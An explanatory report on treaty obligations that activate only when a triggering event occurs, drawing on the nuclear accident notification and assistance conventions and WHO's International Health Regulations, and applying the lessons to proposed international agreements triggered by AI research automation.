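# Treaty obligations that take effect only when a triggering event occurs, and what they offer for AI research automation

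## What a dormant treaty obligation is

A dormant treaty obligation is a duty that a state has accepted but need not perform until a stated condition holds. One example is a promise to report any reactor accident that could reach a neighbouring country. If no such accident happens for fifty years, the state keeps its promise without sending a single report. If a reactor then leaks towards the border, the state must report it at once, and no new negotiation or signature is needed.

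Such duties appear in treaties on nuclear safety, epidemics, sanctions, arms inspection and mutual defence. States have had to perform some of them, but others have never been triggered. Since 2024 a few researchers have proposed similar duties for artificial intelligence (AI). One possible trigger is the point at which AI systems take over the work of developing better AI systems.

### Treaties, parties and entry into force

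The basic vocabulary comes from the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. A state usually takes on the main duties of a major treaty through ratification, the formal act of consenting to be bound, and not through signature alone. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, the gap between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. A state that never signed can join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Entry into force is the moment the treaty starts to bind, and a party is a state that has consented to be bound and for which the treaty is in force.

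The reactor promise is the core of a real treaty, the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The treaty entered into force on 27 October 1986, a month after its adoption, once three states had consented to it and a further thirty days had passed. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency counts 136 parties, including a few international bodies such as the World Health Organization. Australia and Afghanistan both signed on the opening day. According to the Dutch government's list of parties, Australia ratified in September 1987 and became a party the next month. The list shows no ratification by Afghanistan, so the duty to report does not bind it. Under the Vienna Convention, a signatory that has not ratified has a weaker duty, which is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join.

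The Vienna Convention requires parties to perform every treaty in force in good faith, and the law of treaties has no separate category for duties that depend on a future event. A dormant obligation therefore binds a state before it requires the state to do anything. The Convention also bars a party from using its domestic law to excuse a failure to perform. That rule matters more than usual for dormant obligations, because decades may pass between consent and performance, and the government that has to act may have had no part in making the promise.

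### The six parts

How well such a duty works depends on six things: what triggers it, how the trigger is detected, who decides, what the time limits are, what the duty requires, and what happens by default. The nuclear convention offers lessons about each.

The trigger is the event or finding that makes the obligation due. In the Early Notification Convention, it is an accident involving a facility or activity of a party, or of people or companies under its control. The facilities and activities covered range from reactors "wherever located" to the use of radioisotopes to power objects in space. The accident must be releasing radioactive material or be likely to, and the release must have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that could matter for radiological safety in another state. Because a likely release is enough, a report can fall due before anything has reached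 the neighbours. This allows early warning but leaves the trigger vague, because the text gives no radiation dose or quantity of material that would settle a doubtful case.

The convention creates no inspectorate to detect accidents, so the operator and government of the country where an accident happens will usually be the first to know. It offers outside help with detection in only one situation. A party that has no nuclear activities of its own, and borders a non-party with an active nuclear programme, can ask the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to look into setting up a radiation monitoring system.

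The decider is the state, official, council or court that determines whether the trigger has been met. Here the state that had the accident judges first, since the convention names nobody else. Another party may dispute that judgement, but the two must first consult. Either can take the matter to arbitration or the International Court of Justice only if a year passes without a settlement. States may opt out of both procedures when they join, as Uzbekistan did in 2025, according to the Dutch government's treaty record. A ruling might establish who was at fault, but it would come too late to help a neighbour decide whether to keep children indoors.

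The text requires the state to notify "forthwith" and to supply further information "promptly", but it does not define either word in hours.

Once the duty is triggered, the state must tell the IAEA and the countries that the accident affects or may affect what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It must then pass on what it knows about the cause, the character of the release, the weather, the results of monitoring and the protective measures it has taken or plans to take, and it must update this information as the emergency develops. A party may also report lesser accidents voluntarily, so a cautious government can report even when it is unsure whether the duty applies. Each party also has a permanent duty to name an authority and a point of contact that other states can reach at any hour, because otherwise there might be nobody available to handle a report when an accident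 happens.

The default outcome is what happens if the decider does nothing or cannot agree. Under this convention, the default is that no notification is sent. The IAEA must inform other states only once it receives a notification, and the convention has no procedure for the IAEA or a neighbouring state to declare that an accident has occurred. Delay therefore favours a government that would rather not report. Drafters can instead make a measure take effect unless somebody acts to stop it. This choice of default can matter as much as the wording of the trigger.

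### What it is not

A promise to negotiate later is one of several arrangements that resemble a dormant obligation but work differently. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, describe framework conventions, which are treaties that begin with loosely specified obligations and leave later agreements, called protocols, to fill them in. A state that joins a framework convention generally still has to decide whether to accept each protocol. A state with a dormant obligation has already consented to a defined duty, and the only open question is whether the triggering event has happened. The distinction can be unclear in practice, because a treaty may leave some details of a dormant duty for a later body to decide. The duty is still a dormant obligation if a state cannot refuse it after the event without violating the treaty.

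A treaty is legally binding because the governments intended to bind themselves. A political statement may contain the same words and create no legal duty. According to the United Nations guide, governments often choose the title "declaration" when they don't want to create legal duties, as with the 1992 Rio Declaration. But some declarations are treaties, including the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong.

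When a duty starts on a fixed date, nobody has to detect a triggering event or decide whether one has occurred. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that fixed expiry dates are similarly very easy to verify but may fall when the danger is no smaller than before. A fixed date suits a problem that develops on a known schedule, but it will probably be wrong for one that may arrive in two years or in twenty.

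Governments write some treaties, such as the Early Notification Convention, only after a disaster. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and states adopted the convention exactly five months later. Under the ordinary rule against retroactive treaties, it could not govern that accident, but it put a duty in place for the next one. A dormant obligation is an attempt to have such a duty in place before the first disaster.

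### Where the trigger can sit

A triggering event can bring a whole treaty into force, activate a duty within a treaty already in force, or give a party the right to withdraw. The same event could be used for any of these purposes, with different legal consequences.

If a triggering condition determines when the whole treaty enters into force, no state is a party until that condition is met. Many treaties enter into force only after a set number of states ratify them, and some also require particular kinds of state to be among that number. Until then, states that have consented have only a weak duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and that duty lapses if entry into force is unduly delayed. Unless the states arrange otherwise, they also have no working treaty institutions to watch for the event.

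The reactor report is an example of a trigger inside a treaty already in force. This is the most complete form of dormant obligation. The contact points already exist and the parties have already accepted a way of handling disputes, so the event activates only one duty within the existing system.

A conditional right to leave a treaty is strictly the reverse of a dormant obligation, because the trigger releases a state from duties instead of imposing one. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires a withdrawing state to disclose extraordinary events, as did the former Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Under the Early Notification Convention, any party can leave on a year's notice without giving a reason. Finke reviewed eight agreements or treaty regimes on arms and the environment and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole arrangement. They mainly regulate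 the departure of a single dissatisfied state. As with a dormant obligation, somebody has to detect the event that permits withdrawal, and somebody has to decide whether it was serious enough.

### Why the question arises for AI

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: producing and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code), running them, and analysing the results. AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do this work. It ranges from a researcher asking a model for hypotheses to teams of AI systems carrying out every stage. A milestone is a stated level of automation proposed as a trigger, such as AI systems at some company performing all four stages without human direction. Defining a milestone does not settle whether anyone could measure it reliably enough for a treaty.

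Companies already use such thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, describes "if-then commitments", under which a developer takes set precautions once a model reaches a defined capability. Amazon's framework, for example, rules out publicly releasing a model that can automate AI research unless appropriate safeguards are in place. These commitments have a trigger and a duty, but they are company policies and create no obligations between states.

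The case for focusing on this capability is that AI systems that improve AI software would produce more capable systems, which could then make further improvements. Chan and colleagues think at least some acceleration is plausible, though shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could dampen it. Governments would not necessarily speed up to match. They already take years to work out a new technology's effects and respond to them. Chan and colleagues warn that rapid progress could push decision-makers into hasty measures, including restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce, but they concede that it might also spur reform. Even the five months from accident to treaty, which was quick for diplomacy, might be slow compared with AI progress of this kind.

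The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit organisation, proposed a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" in TIME in 2024. Its signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree in advance to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. In the fuller version in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), AI projects above a set amount of computing power would face audits, and an international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes reaching a full agreement in stages. That agreement would include restrictions on AI research, and its stated conditions would determine only when to lift them.

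A government might prefer a conditional limit on AI development because a general limit means giving up benefits immediately, whereas a dormant one doesn't affect them until the trigger occurs. Governments with different forecasts can also sign the same text. One that expects the milestone soon gains a commitment from its rivals, while one that thinks it is remote expects to give up very little. Agreeing before anyone knows who will reach the milestone first also has some advantage, though the uncertainty is only partial. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

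The weakness of the bargain is that its burden arrives all at once, when the trigger occurs. At that point, the state nearest the milestone has the most to lose by complying and possibly the best information about whether the milestone has been reached, so it would have a strong reason to conclude that it has not. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy any condition for relaxing limits on AI, whatever the condition was meant to measure. Presumably they would work just as hard to avoid meeting a condition that imposed limits. A promise that is easy to make early is worth having only if the default outcome and whoever decides whether the trigger has occurred can withstand this pressure.

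On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to accept that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails: human ability to notice failures and step in, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good ends. Burnham's tipping point is similar to a triggering milestone, but he attached no specific duty to reaching it. His office did not specify whether the compact would be a treaty or a political statement.

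## The duty to report a nuclear accident and to answer requests for help

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986 and released radioactive material for about ten days. Most of it fell near the plant, but the wind carried some over Belarus and Russia and as far as Scandinavia. On 28 April, instruments in Sweden recorded raised radiation levels. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening, after the outside world had already learned of it from the Swedish readings (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *Principles and Practice of International Nuclear Law*, 2022).

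On 5 May the leaders of seven large industrial countries, meeting in Tokyo, urged the Soviet Union to supply the information it had so far failed to give. On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accused Western governments of exploiting the disaster for political gain, but in the same broadcast he backed stronger international arrangements for notification, assistance and plant safety. By then the IAEA had begun to respond. Its board decided what to do within a month of the accident, experts took up the drafting in July, and on 26 September a special session of the agency's General Conference adopted the Early Notification Convention and the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency. The Soviet Union ratified the Early Notification Convention that December, and the assistance convention entered into force on 26 February 1987.

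Stephen Burns, a former chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains in a chapter of the OECD volume why the negotiations moved so quickly. Negotiators put off the most divisive subject, reactor safety standards, and states did not adopt a treaty on it until 1994. They could also build on guidelines drawn up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. Another explanation is that the texts left governments a great deal of freedom. Burns quotes the lawyer Carlton Stoiber, who found them full of "weasel words" that let each state decide for itself what to do and what to tell others.

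The timing fits a pattern that Fischer describes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997). Over forty years, governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the agency at a distance when all was well and gave it a larger role when things went badly.

### What makes an accident reportable

Article 1 of the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires a state to report an accident only if four conditions all hold.

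The accident must involve a listed facility or activity. Besides reactors, the list covers fuel cycle plants, waste facilities, the transport and storage of nuclear fuel or radioactive waste, and radioisotopes used in farming, industry, medicine and research. A hospital's radiation source therefore falls within the convention, but nuclear weapons are not on the list.

The duty to report also requires an actual or likely release of radioactive material. If operators lose control of a reactor but regain it before a leak becomes likely, the state does not have to notify its neighbours.

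The duty to report applies only if the release has crossed a border or could cross one. Italy and Saudi Arabia objected to this condition in declarations they made when joining the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, arguing that states should report every accident, including those whose effects stay within their own borders. Under that rule, governments would not have to predict a plume's path before deciding whether they must report.

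The last condition is that the release could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state, a phrase the treaty does not define numerically. Drafters could have chosen a dose to people or a concentration in air, but they would then have had to say where and over what period to measure it. A numerical threshold would also have been awkward for a treaty meant to give early warning, because in the first hours nobody has measurements from the neighbouring country and the government has to guess what the wind will do. The vague wording allows the government to act on that guess, but it also leaves the judgment to the state with the most reason to play down the risk. Burns wonders whether the Soviet Union would have reported Chernobyl even if the convention had been in force.

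Article 1 does not depend on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the IAEA and the OECD developed later, in 1990, to tell the public how serious an event is. National officials rate events from 1 to 7, and both Chernobyl and Fukushima rate 7. Many rated events are of no concern to other countries. The IAEA public list for 2026 includes a theft of medical isotopes in Mexico at level 1 and an overexposed trainee radiographer in the United States at level 2.

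### What the state must send, and when

The first notice is due "forthwith" and can go to the states at risk directly or through the IAEA. The agency must then alert all parties, all its member states, any other state at risk and the relevant international organisations.

The reporting state must "promptly" send technical details, including those a neighbour would need to make its own forecast, such as the quantity of the release and the height at which it entered the air. It need send only what it has at the time, so it cannot delay because its information is incomplete. Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender marks it as confidential. If an affected country asks for more, the reporting state must respond promptly, but only "as far as is reasonably practicable".

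After the Fukushima accident, Russia proposed replacing "forthwith" with a deadline. Its June 2011 amendment would have required a state to report specified information, including a preliminary INES rating, within 24 hours and to publish its monitoring data online. The parties can amend the convention only at a special conference requested by a majority of them. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency volume, 14 states had supported holding one by 2022, far short of a majority, though the proposal remained formally open.

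Article 3 makes it voluntary to report accidents with nuclear weapons. In 1986 China, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States announced that they would report such accidents if the effects might cross a border. Britain repeated the pledge when it ratified, saying that it would in practice notify the IAEA and affected states of such an accident to military facilities or equipment. India called the omission of weapons and weapon tests a serious defect, but ratified because of the five governments' assurances. It explained that it gives public declarations of state policy the same weight as other international commitments. Egypt and Sri Lanka also stated that they read the convention in light of those assurances. Some doubtful states evidently joined partly because of the pledges, although a government that broke its pledge would not breach Article 3.

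A state that suspects its neighbour of breaching the main duty often cannot take the dispute to court, because 37 of the convention's parties have filed declarations against the procedures for compulsory arbitration or referral to the International Court of Justice. Iraq's declaration is partial and rejects only arbitrators appointed by outsiders. The other 36 parties include most of the states with the largest nuclear programmes, among them China, France, Russia and the United States. Britain is the only one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept both procedures. India, Pakistan and Israel have also opted out.

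### A request as the trigger

The Assistance Convention has a simpler trigger, a state's request for help. That state decides whether it needs assistance, so nobody has to measure a release or predict where it will go, and nobody can contest its decision. It can ask another state directly or go through the IAEA.

A state that receives a request for help must promptly decide whether it can help and inform the state that asked. According to the IAEA's summary of the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, each party decides for itself whether to provide assistance, how much and on what terms, so a state that promptly answers "no" has complied. Fewer governments might have joined without that freedom, since a duty to send experts into a radioactive area would be expensive and dangerous. But a country preparing for an accident cannot count on any particular form of help.

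The convention partly offsets this uncertainty with a duty that applies before any accident. Each party must, within the limits of its capabilities, tell the IAEA which experts, equipment and materials it could make available. States now do this by registering with the agency's Response and Assistance Network (RANET). According to the IAEA's *International assistance* page, the agency's Incident and Emergency Centre assesses a request for help and gives initial advice. It may then send a fact-finding mission to evaluate the situation at the site and recommend whether more help is needed. If it is, registered teams may travel there, or specialists may advise from their own countries.

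The OECD volume found that only 35 of 122 parties (29 per cent) had registered anything, and concluded that the rest were not complying with the duty. That judgement is probably too harsh, because a poor country with no radiation specialists to spare has nothing to register. Still, the low figure suggests that governments neglect preparatory duties when no deadline or emergency forces them to act.

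Little public information exists about requests for help. The IAEA's *Prepared to Respond* brochure, from about 2020, says that the centre responds to an average of about 40 events a year, but not how many involved a request for help. In the two most prominent emergencies since Chernobyl, Japan made no formal request in 2011, while Ukraine made one in 2022.

### Fukushima and Ukraine

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out nearly all power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Japan was in contact with the IAEA within about an hour and a half of the earthquake. About 90 minutes later, other states began asking about the plant through the contact points set up under the two conventions. One reactor lost adequate cooling within hours, the second after up to 36 hours and the third after 71. The first message therefore went out before most of the damage had occurred, as a trigger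 based on likely releases is meant to ensure.

Burns considers this consistent with the Early Notification Convention. He also writes that no significant radioactive release reached other countries, so Japan arguably had no strict duty to report and did so out of caution. Later information sharing was weaker. Other countries could not always get radiation measurements in a usable form, and in 2016 the IAEA launched a shared database for such readings. The database does not sound an alarm when a reading rises. In 2011, member states also gave the agency the task of publishing its own analysis of an emergency and its likely consequences. Before that, it had mainly passed on reports from the state where the accident happened.

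Japan's failure to ask for help drew criticism. According to *Nuclear watchdog slams Japan reaction to Fukushima*, an AFP report from June 2011, experts who had visited for the IAEA said that Tokyo never followed the convention on cooperation with states that may need assistance, but should have. The complaint is legally weak, because the Assistance Convention lets a state ask for help but does not require it to. It does show a limit of any trigger that depends on a request, because a government may be too proud, too busy or too confident to make one.

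Ukraine's reports began on 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion, when its nuclear regulator informed the IAEA that the country was under martial law and that there was an alert at the Chornobyl plant. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2022) records that the regulator did so as Ukraine's competent authority under the Early Notification Convention. The same day, the Permanent Mission of Ukraine (2022) in Vienna warned that contact with the country's nuclear plants might fail and promised further reports through the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies, the IAEA's secure website for such notices. According to a Ukrainian account that the United Nations (2022) circulated early in the war, 15 reports had been posted there.

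War also damaged the means of detection. Automatic radiation readings from Chornobyl stopped reaching the IAEA on the first day, and about three weeks later the regulator lost direct contact with the site. Strikes on 1 March damaged telecommunications at the Zaporizhzhia plant, Ukraine's largest. The regulator did pass on some measurements from Chornobyl, which reached 9.46 microsieverts per hour according to Modern Power Systems. The regulator suspected that heavy military vehicles had stirred up soil contaminated in 1986, and the IAEA judged that the levels posed no danger to the public.

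None of this amounted to a reportable release, so Ukraine reported more than Article 1 required. It had good reason to, since each report drew attention to what Russian forces were doing at its plants. Article 1, drafted in 1986, also does not say who must report from an occupied plant. The duty covers a state's own facilities and those of people or companies under its control, but at Chornobyl, Ukrainian staff kept running a Ukrainian plant while Russian troops held the site. The National Commission for Radiation Protection of Ukraine nevertheless alleged a breach of the convention and pointed out that Russia and Belarus had both ratified it.

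Ukraine also asked for assistance before any radioactive release. IAEA officials went there in late March to agree on what the agency would provide, and in late April they brought radiation monitors and protective equipment to Chornobyl. Work on the request was still going on in September (IAEA, 2022). A trigger based on need alone was useful here because Ukraine could get help without first showing that an accident had happened.

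It is hard to say whether any state has formally invoked the Early Notification Convention. Japan acted consistently with it. Ukraine's regulator used the official channel, but its first notice reported martial law and an alert. Neither case is a clear example of a state declaring that an accident on its territory had met all four conditions of Article 1. The convention has shaped routine communication more than it has produced formal declarations.

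### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In late September 2017, monitoring stations in Germany, Austria, Italy and Switzerland began to detect ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope, in the air. No government had reported an accident. Regulators and technical institutes in several countries combined the readings with weather data to work out where the cloud might have started. In November the French institute IRSN placed the most plausible source between the Volga and the Urals, which suggested Russia or possibly Kazakhstan. Dalton (2018), in *Commission Has Failed To Pinpoint Source Of Ru-106 Leak, Says Sweden's SSM*, reported that Russia's own weather service had confirmed "extremely high" concentrations in several parts of the country. Suspicion fell on Mayak, a plant in the region that reprocesses spent nuclear fuel, but the state nuclear corporation Rosatom denied any link between the pollution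 and Mayak's activities.

A Russian research institute, IBRAE, then set up an international commission that included experts from Sweden, France, Germany, Britain, Finland and Norway. It met in January and April 2018 and reached no joint conclusion about the source. Sweden's radiation authority said the available data could not confirm any of the suspected origins. ENSREG, the group of European nuclear safety regulators, had asked the Russian regulator about taking measurements on site and received no positive answer, according to its account *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*. ENSREG stood by its own analysis of where the cloud came from, and no state accepted responsibility.

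The vague threshold made silence easier to excuse. In the Swiss canton of Ticino the concentration was about 40 microbecquerels per cubic metre, 1/17,000 of the Swiss limit for air, and a government could have argued in good faith that so little had no safety significance abroad. That argument is weaker for places nearer the source. Article 1 also covers what a release *could* do, and someone judging that on the day could not have known how thin the cloud would be when it reached the Alps.

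Putting a numerical threshold in the treaty might not have helped, though. If drafters had used something like the Swiss limit, measured in the receiving country, the readings from Ticino would have been too low to require a report. If they had required a report of any release detectable abroad, the duty would have existed, but other governments still could not have shown which state owed it. Rosatom disputed where the ruthenium came from, not whether there was enough of it to matter. Settling that required access to the suspected sites, and the convention gives neither the IAEA nor a neighbouring state any right to it. (The IAEA's special inspections are part of a separate system for checking that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.) Another state could not have forced Russia into court either, because Russia had opted out of both dispute-settlement procedures.

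The larger fault was therefore that the state where the release happened had discretion over whether to report it, and no one else could establish the facts. Even an honest government may depend on a plant operator who would rather keep quiet, and the convention has no remedy for that either.

### Why states report at all

A state is unlikely to keep a large release secret, because its neighbours can detect it with their own instruments. Sweden detected Chernobyl this way in 1986, and in 2017 a far weaker signal was enough to show that a release had occurred and roughly where. A government that expects its neighbours to find out within days gains little by delaying its report, and it loses credibility once they do. The pressure to report is weakest for small releases, which leave too little evidence to identify a particular plant and do too little harm for other governments to demand an explanation.

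The Early Notification Convention also requires little of a state beyond a report and later updates. The state does not have to shut a reactor, admit inspectors or pay compensation under the convention, and separate treaties deal with liability for nuclear damage. A report can still embarrass a government or frighten its customers. The modest duty partly explains why the convention has attracted so many parties. It also means that the good conduct of Japan and Ukraine is limited evidence of how states would behave if reporting brought heavy burdens.

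Parties must maintain staffed contact points, which the IAEA regularly tests. It holds about ten exercises a year, some of which only check whether contact points respond and how quickly. The largest, in 2017, simulated an accident in Hungary for more than 36 hours and involved 83 states. The OECD volume found that seven IAEA member states had given no emergency contact. In January 2026, Energy Jobline (2026) quoted the head of the IAEA's emergency centre, Carlos Torres Vidal, as saying that 173 member states used its notification and assistance systems. Only 132 states are parties to the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, so dozens of states use these systems without having accepted the convention's duty to report an accident.

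## Health emergencies declared by the head of the WHO

The International Health Regulations allow the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) to declare an international emergency over an outbreak even if the affected government disagrees. Under the nuclear convention, by contrast, only the state where an accident happens can trigger the system.

WHO's member states adopted the first version of these rules in 1951 and rewrote them in 2005, after the SARS epidemic showed how poorly they suited a new disease. The 2005 version took effect in 2007 and covers any event that could spread disease across borders, whatever its cause. It has 197 parties.

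The Regulations contain two linked triggers, both based on the concept of a "public health emergency of international concern". A state must notify WHO when it finds that an event on its territory *may* be such an emergency. The Director-General must issue recommendations to governments when he finds that an event *is* one.

### How a state decides whether to notify

Annex 2 of the Regulations is a flow chart for national officials. Four diseases always require notification, even for a single case: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype. For everything else, officials ask four questions:

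- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

An event is notifiable if the answer to two of the four questions is yes. Officials must always apply the questions to some diseases, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, and may also apply them to an unidentified illness.

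The state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event, so a slow assessment postpones the deadline. Annex 1 partly addresses this by requiring each country to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours.

The Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in spring 2026 shows how the chart works. According to WHO (2026), an alert arrived on 5 May about an unknown illness with high mortality in Mongbwalu, a busy mining area in Ituri province, where four health workers had died within four days. An official using Annex 2 that day could not have selected an always-notifiable disease, because nobody knew the cause. But the impact was clearly serious, and a cluster of unexplained deaths among medical staff is unusual. Those two answers were enough to require notifying WHO. There was also reason to answer yes to the third question, on international spread,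 because miners and traders move constantly through Ituri, which borders Uganda and South Sudan. The fourth required a guess about how other governments would react, and a yes would have proved correct when entry bans began two weeks later.

So the event was notifiable about ten days before the virus was identified. That was useful because twenty samples tested negative on a standard Ebola test, and the national laboratory did not identify Bundibugyo virus, a rarer species of Ebola virus with no licensed vaccine, until 15 May. In its mid-May notice, WHO said it was still following up with officials in the DRC and Uganda about the official notification.

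In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011), Haustein and colleagues tested how consistently officials use the chart. They sent ten invented outbreaks to the national offices responsible for notification in 193 countries, and 74 per cent replied. An expert panel judged the same cases separately. For the five events that the panel considered notifiable, a median of 82 per cent of the offices agreed. For the other five, the median was only 51 per cent, about what guessing would give. The offices tended to notify too much, which is the better error in a warning system. Because the outbreaks were invented, no country risked losing tourism or exports by notifying. The study therefore measures how well officials understand the chart, not whether their governments will let them follow it.

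Under the Regulations, a government that keeps quiet about an outbreak can delay the process but can't easily stop it, because WHO may also act on reports from other sources. WHO must first seek verification from the government concerned, which has 24 hours to give an initial reply. If the government declines WHO's offer to help assess a serious risk, WHO may share what it knows with other countries. Other states must also report, as far as practicable, any imported or exported case they find that could spread disease internationally, within 24 hours of finding it.

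### From notification to declaration

An event counts as an emergency only if it is extraordinary, puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease, and potentially needs a coordinated international response. Before deciding, the Director-General consults the affected state. If the two agree that there is an emergency, he asks a committee of outside experts what to recommend. If they do not agree within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency. The affected state may put its case to the committee but may not postpone the meeting. The Director-General makes the final decision in every case.

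The Director-General also chooses the committee's members from a standing roster of experts. Under the Regulations, at least one member should be an expert nominated by the affected state.

Until 2026, Directors-General always consulted a committee before declaring an emergency. On 17 May 2026, the current Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one over the Bundibugyo epidemic without waiting for a committee. In an explanation published three days later, he said that he had consulted the health ministers of the DRC and Uganda and judged that the situation needed urgent action (WHO, 2026). Article 12 is slightly unclear about whether he should have waited. When the Director-General and the affected state agree that there is an emergency, it requires him to seek the committee's advice only on recommendations, but it also lists the committee's advice among the things he must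 consider. The question had no practical effect, because the committee met on 19 May and agreed with him.

WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) sets out Tedros's reasons for declaring an emergency, condition by condition. By 16 May, Ituri had only eight laboratory-confirmed cases, but it also had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than the counts showed. Two travellers with no apparent link to each other had fallen ill in Kampala, Uganda's capital, so the disease had already spread internationally. Tedros acted on what the evidence implied about undetected cases, and a threshold based on confirmed cases would probably have kept him from declaring an emergency at that point.

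Directors-General have made nine such declarations since 2009.

| Emergency | First notice or alert to WHO | Declared | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | Mid-April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | About 2 weeks |
| Wild poliovirus | Long-running disease | 5 May 2014 | Not comparable |
| Ebola, West Africa | Late March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | About 4½ months |
| Birth defects and nerve disorders linked to Zika | October 2015 | 1 February 2016 | About 3 months |
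| Ebola, eastern DRC | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 11½ months |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days |
| Mpox, worldwide | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 11 weeks |
| Mpox, central Africa | Gradual rise from 2023 | 14 August 2024 | No clear start |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo), DRC and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 days |

WHO declared no new emergency in 2025 and ended the second mpox emergency that September. The delays are only roughly comparable, because some outbreaks looked dangerous at once and others grew slowly.

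The longest delay had less to do with missing information than with concern about the effects of a declaration. A committee considered the Ebola outbreak in eastern DRC in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019, and each time advised against declaring an emergency. By the June meeting, the virus had reached Uganda. The acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, said there was nothing to gain from a declaration and possibly a lot to lose, since it might provoke border closures that would hurt the response. That worry was sensible, but the effect of a declaration is not one of the three conditions. The committee had been asked whether an emergency existed, and it based its answer partly on whether declaring one would help. It changed its advice in July, after a case appeared in Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border.

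### January 2020

WHO learned on 31 December 2019 of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China. Tedros convened a committee on 22 January 2020. Its chair, Didier Houssin, said the members split almost evenly, and Tedros asked them to continue the next day. The committee was still divided on 23 January, as the Chinese authorities shut down travel out of Wuhan. China had by then reported 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths. Several members thought it too early to declare an emergency, which the committee attributed partly to the "restrictive and binary nature" of the decision. They suggested that WHO develop an intermediate level of alert.

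Tedros could have declared an emergency anyway. He chose not to, saying the outbreak was an emergency in China but not yet a global one. He then flew to Beijing and met President Xi Jinping on 28 January.

The committee reconvened on 30 January, and this time almost all its members favoured a declaration. China now had 7,711 confirmed cases and 170 deaths. Another 18 countries had reported 83 cases between them, and in three of those countries the virus had passed from person to person. Tedros declared the emergency that evening. He also relayed the committee's advice against restricting travel or trade.

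The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which Tedros set up at the request of member states, found in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021) that the outbreak probably met the criteria by 22 January, a week before the declaration. The panel was more critical of most governments, which did little in February while they waited to see how the virus spread. Their delay lasted about a month, compared with the week lost because the committee was divided.

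### What a declaration requires of states

No rule required governments to act on the declaration, so their inaction in February 2020 did not break one. A declaration obliges the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless he renews them. These recommendations are not binding on governments under either the 2005 text or the amended one.

A declaration allows WHO to share with all states information that an affected government gave it in confidence. Since September 2025, a declaration has also required WHO to help countries get vaccines, medicines and tests on fair terms. But it creates nothing like a binding duty to act for states outside the outbreak area.

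The Regulations restrain governments that go further than WHO advises. A country may impose stricter measures if it bases them on science and no reasonably available alternative would interfere less with travel. If it refuses entry to travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, it must tell WHO within 48 hours and explain why, unless WHO has recommended the measure. It must also review the measure within three months. WHO can ask it to reconsider, and an affected state can demand consultations. Arbitration is available only between states that have agreed to it.

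These restraints have had little effect in major emergencies. An expert panel that assessed WHO's response to Ebola in West Africa reported in 2015 that nearly a quarter of member states had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not called for. By 27 February 2020, 38 countries had reported to WHO that their COVID-19 measures significantly interfered with international traffic. The real number was presumably higher, since this counts only countries that reported.

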